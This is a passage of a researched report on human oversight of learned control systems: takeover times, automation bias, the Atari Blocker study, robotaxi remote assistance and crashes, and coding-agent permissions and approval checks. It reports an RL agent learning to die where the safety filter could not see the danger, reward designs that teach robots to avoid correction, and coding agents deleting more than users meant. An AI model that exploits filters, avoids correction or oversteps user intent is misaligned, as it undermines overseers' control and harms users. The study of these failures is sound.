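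The claim that reliable automation makes people less watchful has better support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task manually. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered equally often whether or not the automation was reliable, but its experiment had only 16 participants, all from the organisation that ran it. If reliable automation does make people less watchful, then the longer a policy performs well, the less likely its supervisors are to notice when it fails.

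### How long a takeover takes

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers who had to take back control from an automated car. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 90 m. Averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Average takeover times don't show how slow the slowest drivers are, yet Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from these outliers. In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, about one in 40 would need more than 8 seconds. Real takeover times have a longer tail of slow responses, so the true share is probably higher.

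Takeover time ends when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, whether or not that is the right thing to do. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that this may be too short, partly because drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation. The studies they compared recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these warnings left drivers about six seconds after taking control, more than twice as long as the takeover itself. This fits Bainbridge's point that people need time to understand what is happening. But drivers may ignore a very early warning because it can look like a false alarm.

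Nearly all of these experiments used simulators, which may make drivers look slower than they are. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars. But the experiments also make supervision look easier than it is, because an alert told the driver to take over in all but 34 of the 520 results that Zhang and colleagues collected. In those 34, the cue was a visible event on the road. A learned policy can choose a bad action without triggering any alert, and takeover time does not include the time a person needs to notice the bad action.

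### Accepting wrong advice

Speed matters less when a human is in the loop. The danger then is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

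Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 among students. The effect may have been smaller because participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested US military cadets and members of the public on identifying aircraft, in rounds where they could check the answer by eye. Fewer than 10% of responses in either group followed wrong advice.

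How easily people can check an automated system seems to greatly affect how well they supervise it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's errors when doing so took extra effort. Checking an opaque policy is often hard. When the ENEOS policy moved the valves in a way the operators had never considered, they had no right answer to look up and had to wait to see what the column did.

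### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested whether a person could stop a learning agent from making even one disastrous mistake. They used three Atari games and defined a catastrophe in each. For the first four and a half hours of training, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and replaced any catastrophic action before it took effect. The agent also received a penalty for each attempt.

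The team then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions. The Blocker took over for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. It is a safety filter that learned from human examples instead of using a model of the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
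| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker for Pong also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

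The Road Runner result still amounts to 100 deaths per million frames. An agent can score more in that game by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for most of training, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker did not detect the danger, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

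The researchers rechecked the 20,000 frames of training data and found that some of the human labels were wrong. Correcting them took 20 minutes and reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20, but not to zero. As with KataGo's opponents, training had rewarded a policy for finding a weakness in another network.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them, and those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent that is still learning can therefore become dangerous again if someone removes the filter after a long safe period.

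### The cost of watching

The human time needed to train a Blocker is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, supervision took 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or a little over four hours. It was this short because the untrained agent tried something catastrophic about once every 166 observations. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it tried one only about once every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that safe would have taken about 110 days of non-stop watching, or some 330 eight-hour shifts. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every dangerous ledge, the researchers estimated at least a year.

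The safer a policy is, the longer a person must watch to see it make a mistake. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to more complex environments. Their test was also favourable to the human, who could slow the game down and avert every catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game. A person supervising a car on a real road cannot slow the traffic down, and often cannot prevent a crash by intervening at the last moment.

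### Robots that learn from corrections

Robotics researchers now use human interventions mainly to speed up learning. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches a robot arm practise and takes over with a hand controller when it gets stuck or runs into trouble. Robots learned to insert memory cards, assemble furniture and fit a car dashboard, mostly within one to two and a half hours. They then succeeded in all 100 test attempts at almost every task, while robots that only imitated people averaged a 49.7% success rate. Without live corrections, a robot with ten times the usual number of recorded demonstrations inserted memory cards in 48% of attempts and never fitted the dashboard.

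As the robots improved, they needed fewer interventions and eventually none. But a hundred successes without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. For two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, the researchers relied on recorded demonstrations because live correction was impractical.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people supervising a simulated robot arm in 24 training runs. People stepped in after progress had stalled for a while, not in response to one bad action. The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, and people's corrections were often worse than what a fully trained policy would have done. Waiting for progress to stall works when a robot is fumbling with a shirt button, but not when its next movement could injure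 someone.

Teegavarapu and colleagues then designed a learning method, Q-OIL, around these findings. It gives the robot a bonus for the corrected actions to encourage it to explore similar ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of that bonus back to the steps before the intervention, so the robot would learn to get into situations that need correcting. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping a separate estimate of future reward that leaves out the bonus. An earlier method, RLIF, instead penalises the robot when a person steps in, which creates the same incentive that kept Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot indoors.

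On a real robot arm, Q-OIL achieved success rates 10–50% higher than other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. But one person supervised all of those runs, so the results may not hold for other supervisors. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of interventions strongly affected how well robots learned. It recommends a procedure for when to intervene, but notes that operators cannot follow it strictly.

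### Which remedies help

Zhang and colleagues measured how several conditions change takeover time by comparing groups within the same experiment.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Sound or vibration alert instead of a visual one alone | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Any alert instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster |
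| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds slower |

A car at 120 km/h travels 33 m in a second. Only a few studies have found a benefit from sound and vibration alerts, though it makes sense that a driver looking at a phone would miss a light on the dashboard. The evidence that practice helps comes from drivers repeating a takeover during the same experiment. Bainbridge recommended more demanding practice, with a short period of manual control in every shift, or regular simulator training where that is impossible. These experiments do not test whether that would preserve an operator's skill for years.

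Explaining the machine's advice has not clearly helped people reject it when it is wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, clearer explanations led people to accept 94% of correct advice, up from 88%, but left them no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time with an explanation and 51.3% without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

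Systems can also be designed to ask people for help less often. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned program to make some of the corrections. On five real robot tasks, it cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL, and average success rose by 8.6%. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), the program also controls when to intervene and when to return control, and a person can still take over if needed. This saves labour, but it leaves the person with the rare, difficult cases that Bainbridge warned about. Saunders and colleagues suggested calling a person only when the agent nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation, but noted that such a system must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

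Bainbridge advised matching the response to an emergency to the time available. An operator can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is wrong. If it can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

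### Short sessions and real shifts

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing tasks similar to their usual work found much weaker effects or none. Unlike students and online workers, a plant operator may have to deal with the consequences of accepting a wrong answer.

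Other features of these studies probably make supervisors look better than they are. Sessions are typically short. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, for example, each of 38 doctors took part for about an hour, which is too short for skills to fade or for trust to grow as it would over years of trouble-free operation. Failures are also far more common than in real use. Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 50 cases, while the supervisor of a good industrial policy might see one serious fault in several years. Volunteers who agree to watch a machine for an experiment may well expect it to fail.

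Airports measure baggage screeners' performance on the job by adding simulated weapons to the images they check. A plant could similarly show its operators simulated faults during normal shifts and record how many they catch. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting the system.

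## Driverless cars: operating records and accident investigations

Driverless cars drive among people who never agreed to be in a trial, and public agencies investigate when the cars fail. The public record on driverless cars therefore depends less on what companies choose to publish than the record on cooling plants and chemical columns does.

### How much of the driving is learned

Companies disclose little about how much of the driving they leave to learned policies. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them about the people who assist their vehicles remotely, and the replies also mention the software. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) calls the trucking company's driving system "a platform that combines hardware, software, and data services". Waymo's reply mentions "redundant compute, sensors, and software". Neither description separates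 the learned parts from the hand-written ones.

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and runs the largest robotaxi service in the US. In 2022, its researchers reported that further training with reinforcement learning reduced the safety failures of a driving policy trained to imitate people by over 38% in the hardest test scenarios. In December 2025, Waymo described a large neural network that generates the car's planned path and a separate onboard layer that checks the path. It has not published the layer's rules or how often they change a path.

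The publicly known fixed rules for Waymo's cars include keeping to posted speed limits, driving only within set areas and treating a traffic light without power as a four-way stop. The cars' crash record therefore reflects the combined performance of learned networks, fixed rules and remote staff.

### Advice that the car can refuse

In remote assistance, human staff respond to requests from driverless cars without steering them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. They do not watch the cars. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a shared pool of agents. One agent answers, then takes the next request from any car in the fleet. Agents' tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty to suggesting a path around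 an obstacle.

A Waymo car keeps driving itself while it waits for help from a remote agent, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. The car can also reject the agent's advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to enter the path.

A human operator can usually overrule an automated system, as at the ENEOS chemical plant, but a Waymo car can overrule its remote human agent. One reason is that the agent sees the road slightly late. Waymo puts the median one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 35 mph travels about 4 m in 250 milliseconds. The time the agent needs to look and think matters much more than this delay. Waymo describes the total wait only as "a matter of seconds", but in 20 seconds the same car would travel more than 300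 m. Remote assistance cannot prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo says it is not meant to.

Agents who answer a stream of questions from cars avoid the long, uneventful monitoring that made people inattentive in laboratory experiments. But a car sends a request only if its software detects a reason to, so nobody is watching when the software makes an error it doesn't detect.

### What seven companies disclosed and withheld

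*Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the companies' answers.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Where staff work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 ms |
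| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Zoox | No | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Tesla staff can drive a car remotely only as a last resort, to move it out of an awkward position, and can take control only when it is nearly stationary. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle, but Waymo had used the tool only in training.

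The senator's office criticises Waymo for employing about half of its remote assistance agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replies that it trains them on US road rules and leaves emergencies to a US-based team. No federal standard sets a maximum delay for remote assistance, so each company chooses its own.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often staff step in. Waymo said that the number would reveal trade secrets and was "not material" to judging the system, because the cars resolve so many requests alone. The companies also withheld a more useful figure that the senator had requested, which is how often an agent's answer changes what the car does. If agents almost always confirm the car's plan, the company could drop many of the checks, but if they often correct it, the crash record depends heavily on them.

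In its reply of 17 February 2026, Waymo also declined to list incidents in which remote assistance had played a part. Two weeks later, federal investigators published an account of one such incident, in which a car had passed a school bus in Austin.

### Tempe, 2018: two automatic brakes held back

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself, with a test driver behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

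The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 m away. The software kept reclassifying her, as a vehicle, an unknown object or a bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had not designed it to handle pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because false alarms had been making the cars brake unnecessarily. The delay was also meant to give the driver time to take over. After that second, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and in such cases the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

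The car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 23 m from the point of impact when the software detected the danger. A rough calculation suggests that without the pause, braking immediately at 7 m/s², the most Uber's system permitted, the car would have hit her at about 15 mph.

Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its emergency braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them.

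The test driver, the only remaining safeguard, was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

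Like the engineers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, Uber had to balance preventing crashes with avoiding unwanted interventions. It reduced unwanted braking by relying on a person to handle real emergencies. That person had about one second to act, less than half the average time drivers needed in takeover experiments.

### San Francisco, 2023: a car that moved when it should have stayed still

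In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but ran into her and stopped with her underneath. It then drove forward, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching about 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

The second movement was a safety response. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after certain collisions, including side impacts, so that they would not block the road. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, and it had also lost track of the pedestrian.

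The rule was sensible for a minor side impact. But it relied on the same perception software that had just failed, much as BCOOLER's check on its actions relied on the same networks that chose them. A backup manoeuvre based on wrong information about the car's surroundings can do more harm than no manoeuvre. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of collision.

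California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash, judging the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said Cruise had first shown it video that ended before the car dragged the pedestrian. Cruise disputed this. Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024. The California State Assembly lists Cruise as the only company to have lost both its permit for public service and its permit for driverless testing.

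NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a later crash, after which a Waymo car stayed in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the side of the road. A nine-year-old girl had run into the road between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The car, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries, and the agent called the emergency services before moving the car. This order lets a person check that nobody is under the car before it moves, though the car blocks the lane in the meantime.

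### San Francisco, 2025: more questions than staff could answer

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told the cars to pull over and park.

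Waymo has not published how long an agent spends on each request. If each took 20 seconds, 70 agents would clear 210 requests a minute. That is 7% of a fleet of 3,000, so a backlog would grow whenever more than 7% of the cars sent a request in the same minute. If 10% did so every minute, the backlog would grow by 90 requests a minute. After ten minutes, 900 requests would be waiting, and a new one would take more than four minutes to reach an agent.

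If the questions are harder and each takes a minute to answer, 70 agents can keep up with only 2.3% of the fleet. These staffing figures date from two months after the blackout, so a different number of agents may have been on duty that day.

Total workload was probably not the problem. Even if all 7,000 crossings had produced a request, 70 agents working at 20 seconds each could have cleared them in 33 minutes. The requests must have come in bursts, taken much longer than 20 seconds, or gone to the limited number of agents with the right certification. A company that staffs for average demand is relying on cars needing help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds of them need it at once.

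The same arithmetic gives an upper limit for the number Waymo withheld. Its fleet drives a combined total of about 24,000 miles each hour, and 70 agents could answer at most 12,600 requests in that time. On these assumptions, agents answer at most one request for every 1.9 miles driven, and presumably far fewer.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, considered several explanations for the stopped cars in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before Waymo published its own. He suggested that the mobile network might have failed, or that the cars might have rejected everything the agents proposed. He also suspected that the system sorted requests poorly. Some of the stopped cars were blocking other Waymo cars, so agents may have needed to move them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system hands out each request separately to whichever agent is free.

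Waymo's main remedy was to send the cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with fewer requests for confirmation from human agents. It had introduced these requests as a precaution when the service was small. Reducing them shortens the queue but also removes some human checks. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents had been correcting them, a figure that Waymo and the other companies withheld.

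### Austin, 2026: a wrong answer to the right question

On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one.

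The car behaved correctly until it received the agent's advice. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. Seeing them may have misled the agent, but the NTSB has not yet determined a cause.

All seven companies had assured Senator Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but his office argues that this incident casts doubt on the claim. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist in the way. This safeguard is weakest when the car requests help because its sensor data are ambiguous, since it cannot use those data to check the answer in the same way.

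The agent probably had a US driving licence and saw a current picture, though the senator's office questions both. The agent worked at one of Waymo's US centres, where the typical delay is 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still.

One remedy would be to require a second agent to confirm any "no", since a wrong "no" can put a child in danger. The car could still accept a "yes" from one agent, because a wrong "yes" only makes it wait briefly. The second check would add to the queue, and two people looking at the same unclear video may make the same mistake.

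Waymo had already tried to fix the problem in software, recalling 3,067 cars in December 2025 after earlier incidents with school buses. For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update. A month after the recall, the Austin school district reported the January incident, and two days later it reported another.

### Why stopping is not always safe

In Austin, the car only had to stay where it was. Engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice for any ground vehicle, and the simulated braking filters described earlier rely on this assumption. Those filters help keep a car from hitting things but do not account for what might hit it.

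A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 104 m to stop from 65 mph on a freeway, but only about 26 m from 25 mph. A car stopped in a lane just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill may therefore be deadly on a freeway even if it would be a minor nuisance on a city street. A stopped car can also block an ambulance or force other drivers into the oncoming lane.

Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Aurora's trucks, for example, should pull safely off the freeway if nobody answers a request. Motional's cars come to a controlled stop, and the company may send someone to collect them. Smith has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard, so that a company cannot count stopping in a live traffic lane as a safe outcome.

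Smith's argument also affects how regulators classify the cars. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, which means it can handle its own failures without a person within its permitted area. Level 3 systems need a human who is ready to take over. Smith argues that Level 3 may be the more accurate label if a car waiting for an agent pauses in traffic where a human driver would not.

Pulling over is safer than stopping in a lane, but it is much harder. The car has to find a free space, cross other lanes and confirm that nobody is in the way. Cruise's car got the last step wrong. Unlike an emergency stop on a factory robot, pulling over requires most of the car's driving ability, when part of that ability may have failed.

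Clearing a whole area is even harder. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that companies must now answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also electronically order a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. According to Sierra Daily News, cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter. Software can easily keep cars out by adding the area to a list of forbidden places, but cars already inside may be unable to leave in gridlock like that of December 2025.

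### The crash record

Waymo's overall crash record is nevertheless much better than that of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without anyone behind the wheel up to June 2026. They had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same cities. That is 82% fewer, or a reduction of about 840 injury crashes over the whole distance. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

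Waymo counts its own cars' crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal regulators require. It calculates the crash rate for human drivers from police reports and estimates of traffic in the same counties. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city.

It also raises the human rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

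Other choices in Waymo's comparison with human drivers are harder to check. The comparison includes all human drivers, even drunk ones and those in old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo acknowledges that it lacks suitable mileage data to compare its cars with only sober drivers or only taxi drivers. It also cannot adjust for the time of day, and the cities where it operates get little snow.

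The reduction varies with the kind of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% rarer than for human drivers, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48% rarer. Rear-end crashes made up 88 of Waymo's roughly 180 injury crashes. Unexpected braking or stopping could cause some of them, but the totals combine crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car with those in which a Waymo car hit another vehicle.

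The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars and human drivers for 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the narratives of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries.

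The institute's figures vary widely by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different periods and different kinds of crash, but they show how much the reported reduction depends on what researchers count.

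The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes two limits of the institute's comparison. It includes no driving on freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so a collision puts fewer people at risk of injury. The second limit also applies to Waymo's 82% figure.

Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. Regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates.

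The record is strong evidence that the whole system, including its rules and remote staff, injures fewer people than human drivers do on city streets. It is weaker evidence about rare failures. A kind of failure that had never occurred in 271 million miles could still happen as often as once every 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers 90 million miles in about five months.

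### Off the freeway

The crash record also omits dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service because its cars had been driving into closed construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars passing the signs that closed the entry ramps. Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars in June, after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Waymo later resumed its freeway service.

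The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no collisions or injuries, so it does not add to the injury statistics, but a car that drives into a work zone at speed can kill workers.

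The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The order covers both public service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), but continued city rides.

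Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports that a second recall followed 11 entries into closed freeway lanes, and that Waymo had no final fix. In the meantime, the safeguard is to keep the cars off freeways. This is the simplest kind of action constraint, since it needs only a map and the car's position. The earlier software fix had to make the cars recognise closures, which can be marked in many ways.

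Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with no entries. Waymo is currently testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

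## Software agents: permissions, approval prompts and incident reports

A software agent is a language model connected to a computer. It can do almost anything a person can do at a keyboard, a much wider range of actions than a robotaxi's steering, accelerating, braking and signalling. The model writes a command, a program runs it and returns the output to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Developers train these models on text and then partly by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests. The resulting policy is opaque, and its observations and actions are mostly text.

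Coding agents have the best publicly documented restraints, because Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on those around Claude Code and Codex. Both companies sell the products they are measuring.

### Familiar restraints in software

The software equivalent of an action constraint is a permission list. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code may always read and search files. It may also edit files inside the project folder, where version control records every change so the user can reverse it. Other actions, such as running programs or contacting websites, need a further check. A spending limit is a similar constraint, which a bank can enforce by declining payments without knowing anything about the agent. The limit has to cover total spending, because an agent limited only to $50 per purchase could make a hundred purchases.

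Isolation limits what an agent can reach. *How we contain Claude across products*, published by Anthropic, describes three designs. Code written by the company's chat assistant runs in a temporary workspace on Anthropic's servers, so it can neither damage files on the user's computer nor work on them there. Claude Code runs on the user's machine, where a sandbox lets commands read files but write only inside the project folder. The sandbox also blocks network access by default. Claude Cowork, a product for office workers, runs code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can access only the folders the user has chosen. One setting lets the agent change files but not delete them.

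These boundaries apply to every command the agent writes, but they have gaps. Anthropic warns that an agent with any network access can still leak whatever it can read. The virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from the security software that companies use to monitor their computers.

A person or an automatic check approves each action that crosses a boundary. Software can also let users undo actions, which is rarely possible in an industrial plant, where a chemical spill, for example, can't be reversed. A hosting company can keep a deleted database for two days in case the owner wants it back. To stop an agent, a user can close its program or cancel the credentials that give it access to other systems.

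### What engineers lose when there is no plant

A coding agent's actions are harder to restrict than those of BCOOLER, the cooling-plant controller, which chose 12 settings, each within a known range. Each of the agent's actions is a line of text, and a single line can start a program that does many other things. Permission lists can therefore allow actions that the user did not intend. For example, a user who tires of approving Python scripts may add a rule that allows every command beginning with "python". This rule permits nearly everything, because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found such rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff.

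Engineers also have no agreed model of a software agent's environment. To compute a shield for a drone, they list every place the wind might push it, but nobody can list everything that might happen on a company's servers and the systems connected to them.

The greatest difficulty is defining harm in advance. A cooling plant can have a fixed limit, such as keeping its water at or below 45°F, but deleting old versions of a program may be what the user wanted. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code, and the agent deleted versions on a remote server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. A list of forbidden commands can't separate these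 cases from legitimate ones, because whether a command is harmful depends on what the user meant.

### How often people approve

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command that its permission list did not cover. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. The company had earlier put the figure at 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips approval.

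Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of what it checks. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

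The check allowed six commands that a human tester had refused. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have raised the number stopped only slightly, from 937 to 943.

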